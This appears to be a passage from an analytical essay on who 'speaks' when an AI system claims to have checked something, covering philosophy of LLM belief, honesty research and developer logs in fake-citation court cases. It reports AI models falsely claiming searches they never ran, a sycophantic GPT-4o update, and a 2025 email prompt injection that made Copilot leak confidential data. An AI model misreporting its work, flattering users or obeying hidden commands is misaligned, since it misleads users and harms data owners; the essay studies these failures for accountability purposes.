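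Real results can show the same pattern. When the Princeton team tested models on finding citation errors, turning the model into an agent with search raised the share of errors caught by 19.7 points for GPT-5 but only 11.6 points for Qwen3-8B. Causes can also combine within the model's training. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes in the flattering GPT-4o update "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem together.

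With 100 challenges in each cell of the invented table, the 28-point application effect would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. The 6-point effect would have a margin of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 100 challenges should come from different conversations, since replaying the same conversation 100 times would reveal little about others.

### Who says "I double-checked"?

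The experiment compares parts of the software but doesn't settle which part makes the claim. *Talking About Large Language Models* gives an example in which Alice asks her friend Bob and BOT, a simple question-answering system, which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Bob can look at a map, ask somebody who knows, or change his mind after an argument, but the model inside BOT can't do any of these things. It may contain the information as an encyclopedia does, but people who say Wikipedia "knew" something don't mean it literally.

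Shanahan therefore considers it a category mistake to say that the bare model believes Burundi is south of Rwanda. It makes sense to ask whether the whole system believes it, although he thinks a system as simple as BOT doesn't have beliefs. One that regularly consulted outside sources and corrected itself would come closer. Shanahan later denied having meant that chatbots are "just" predictors or can never have beliefs. On this account, only the model and its application together can check whether *Varghese* exists.

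Research on honesty usually treats the model as the speaker. For example, Ren and colleagues test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. Researchers at Anthropic imagine a "truth serum" that makes a language model's text "truthful to the best of its own knowledge". They describe honesty as a property the model should keep when a developer puts it into another product. The two-by-two experiment could test this view. If an honest version of a model made fewer false reports in every application, it would be useful to treat honesty as a property of the model. If its advantage vanished in some applications, the result would favour Shanahan's focus on the whole system.

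Shanahan's argument is stronger for invented cases than for false reports of checking. The model can't inspect the outside world to find out whether *Varghese* exists, but that limit doesn't explain why a model reports a search when its own context contains no search.

Chalmers offers a third view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and not to the abstract model or the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this concentrates on the mechanics and neglects phenomenology, roughly what experience is like from the inside. An investigator with a tool log needs the mechanics, though the objection may be fair when applied to a theory of artificial minds.

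The same sentence can be true under one of the three views and false under another. Suppose the application runs a search first, and the model then says, "I searched Westlaw." That is true of the whole system, but the model only read the results. Or suppose the developer switches models partway through a conversation, and the second model says, "I looked that up earlier", but the first model requested the search. That is false if "I" means the second model, but true if it means the entity that continues through the conversation. An investigator can avoid the problem by recording which component did what and leaving "I" out of the report.

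*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) treats the whole generative system as the speaker without ascribing intent to it, so calling the system a speaker need not imply that it intends to deceive anyone. The paper also holds that the meaning of the system's output depends on how the human hearer understands it. On this account, "upon double-checking" is a report of a check because users understand it as one.

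There is also some evidence that models don't connect an assertion with the speaker's state as people do. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 models on Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe it is." Such a sentence could be true, but it is odd because asserting something normally implies believing it. The models largely recognised the oddness, but not by reasoning about the speaker. If the same holds when they write about themselves, a model might produce "I found the case on Westlaw" without considering that this requires having used Westlaw. However, the study tested only judgements about sentences, and larger commercial models may differ.

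### What developers have and outsiders lack

A user has the displayed text and perhaps a chat history. The developer may also have the system prompt, tool errors, hidden reasoning and a log of changes to each version, and can replay the conversation while examining the network's internal activity. Users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID that lets the company find the matching logs. They still depend on the company to investigate and publish what it finds, and Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of it.

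Even when a company admits a fault, outsiders may be unable to tell which layer caused it. In 2025 researchers found that malicious commands hidden in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what had happened. From those notices, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's safeguards had not stopped the attack, but not whether the model had mistaken the commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

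Sometimes no single company has the full record. A legal publisher that uses another company's model would normally have the system prompt, the search log and the displayed text, while the model's developer may have a record of the model's reasoning that the publisher never receives. A court applying the tests above might need records from both.

Privacy is an obstacle, since the logs of a legal research program contain clients' secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting them for ordinary incident reports and giving investigators secure access to fuller records in serious cases. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which they store no data by default. A law firm could have good reasons to want such an agreement, but if one of its lawyers later filed an invented case, the model's developer might have no records to examine.

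Ordinary records don't last long either. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. In *Wadsworth*, the judge asked about the fake cases 15 days after the lawyers filed them. In *Mata*, 64 days passed between the brief and the judge's first order raising sanctions. A 30-day limit would have erased the AI company's copy of the original research by then, but Avianca's lawyers had reported the missing cases two weeks after the brief. If they had also asked for the logs to be kept, some might have survived.
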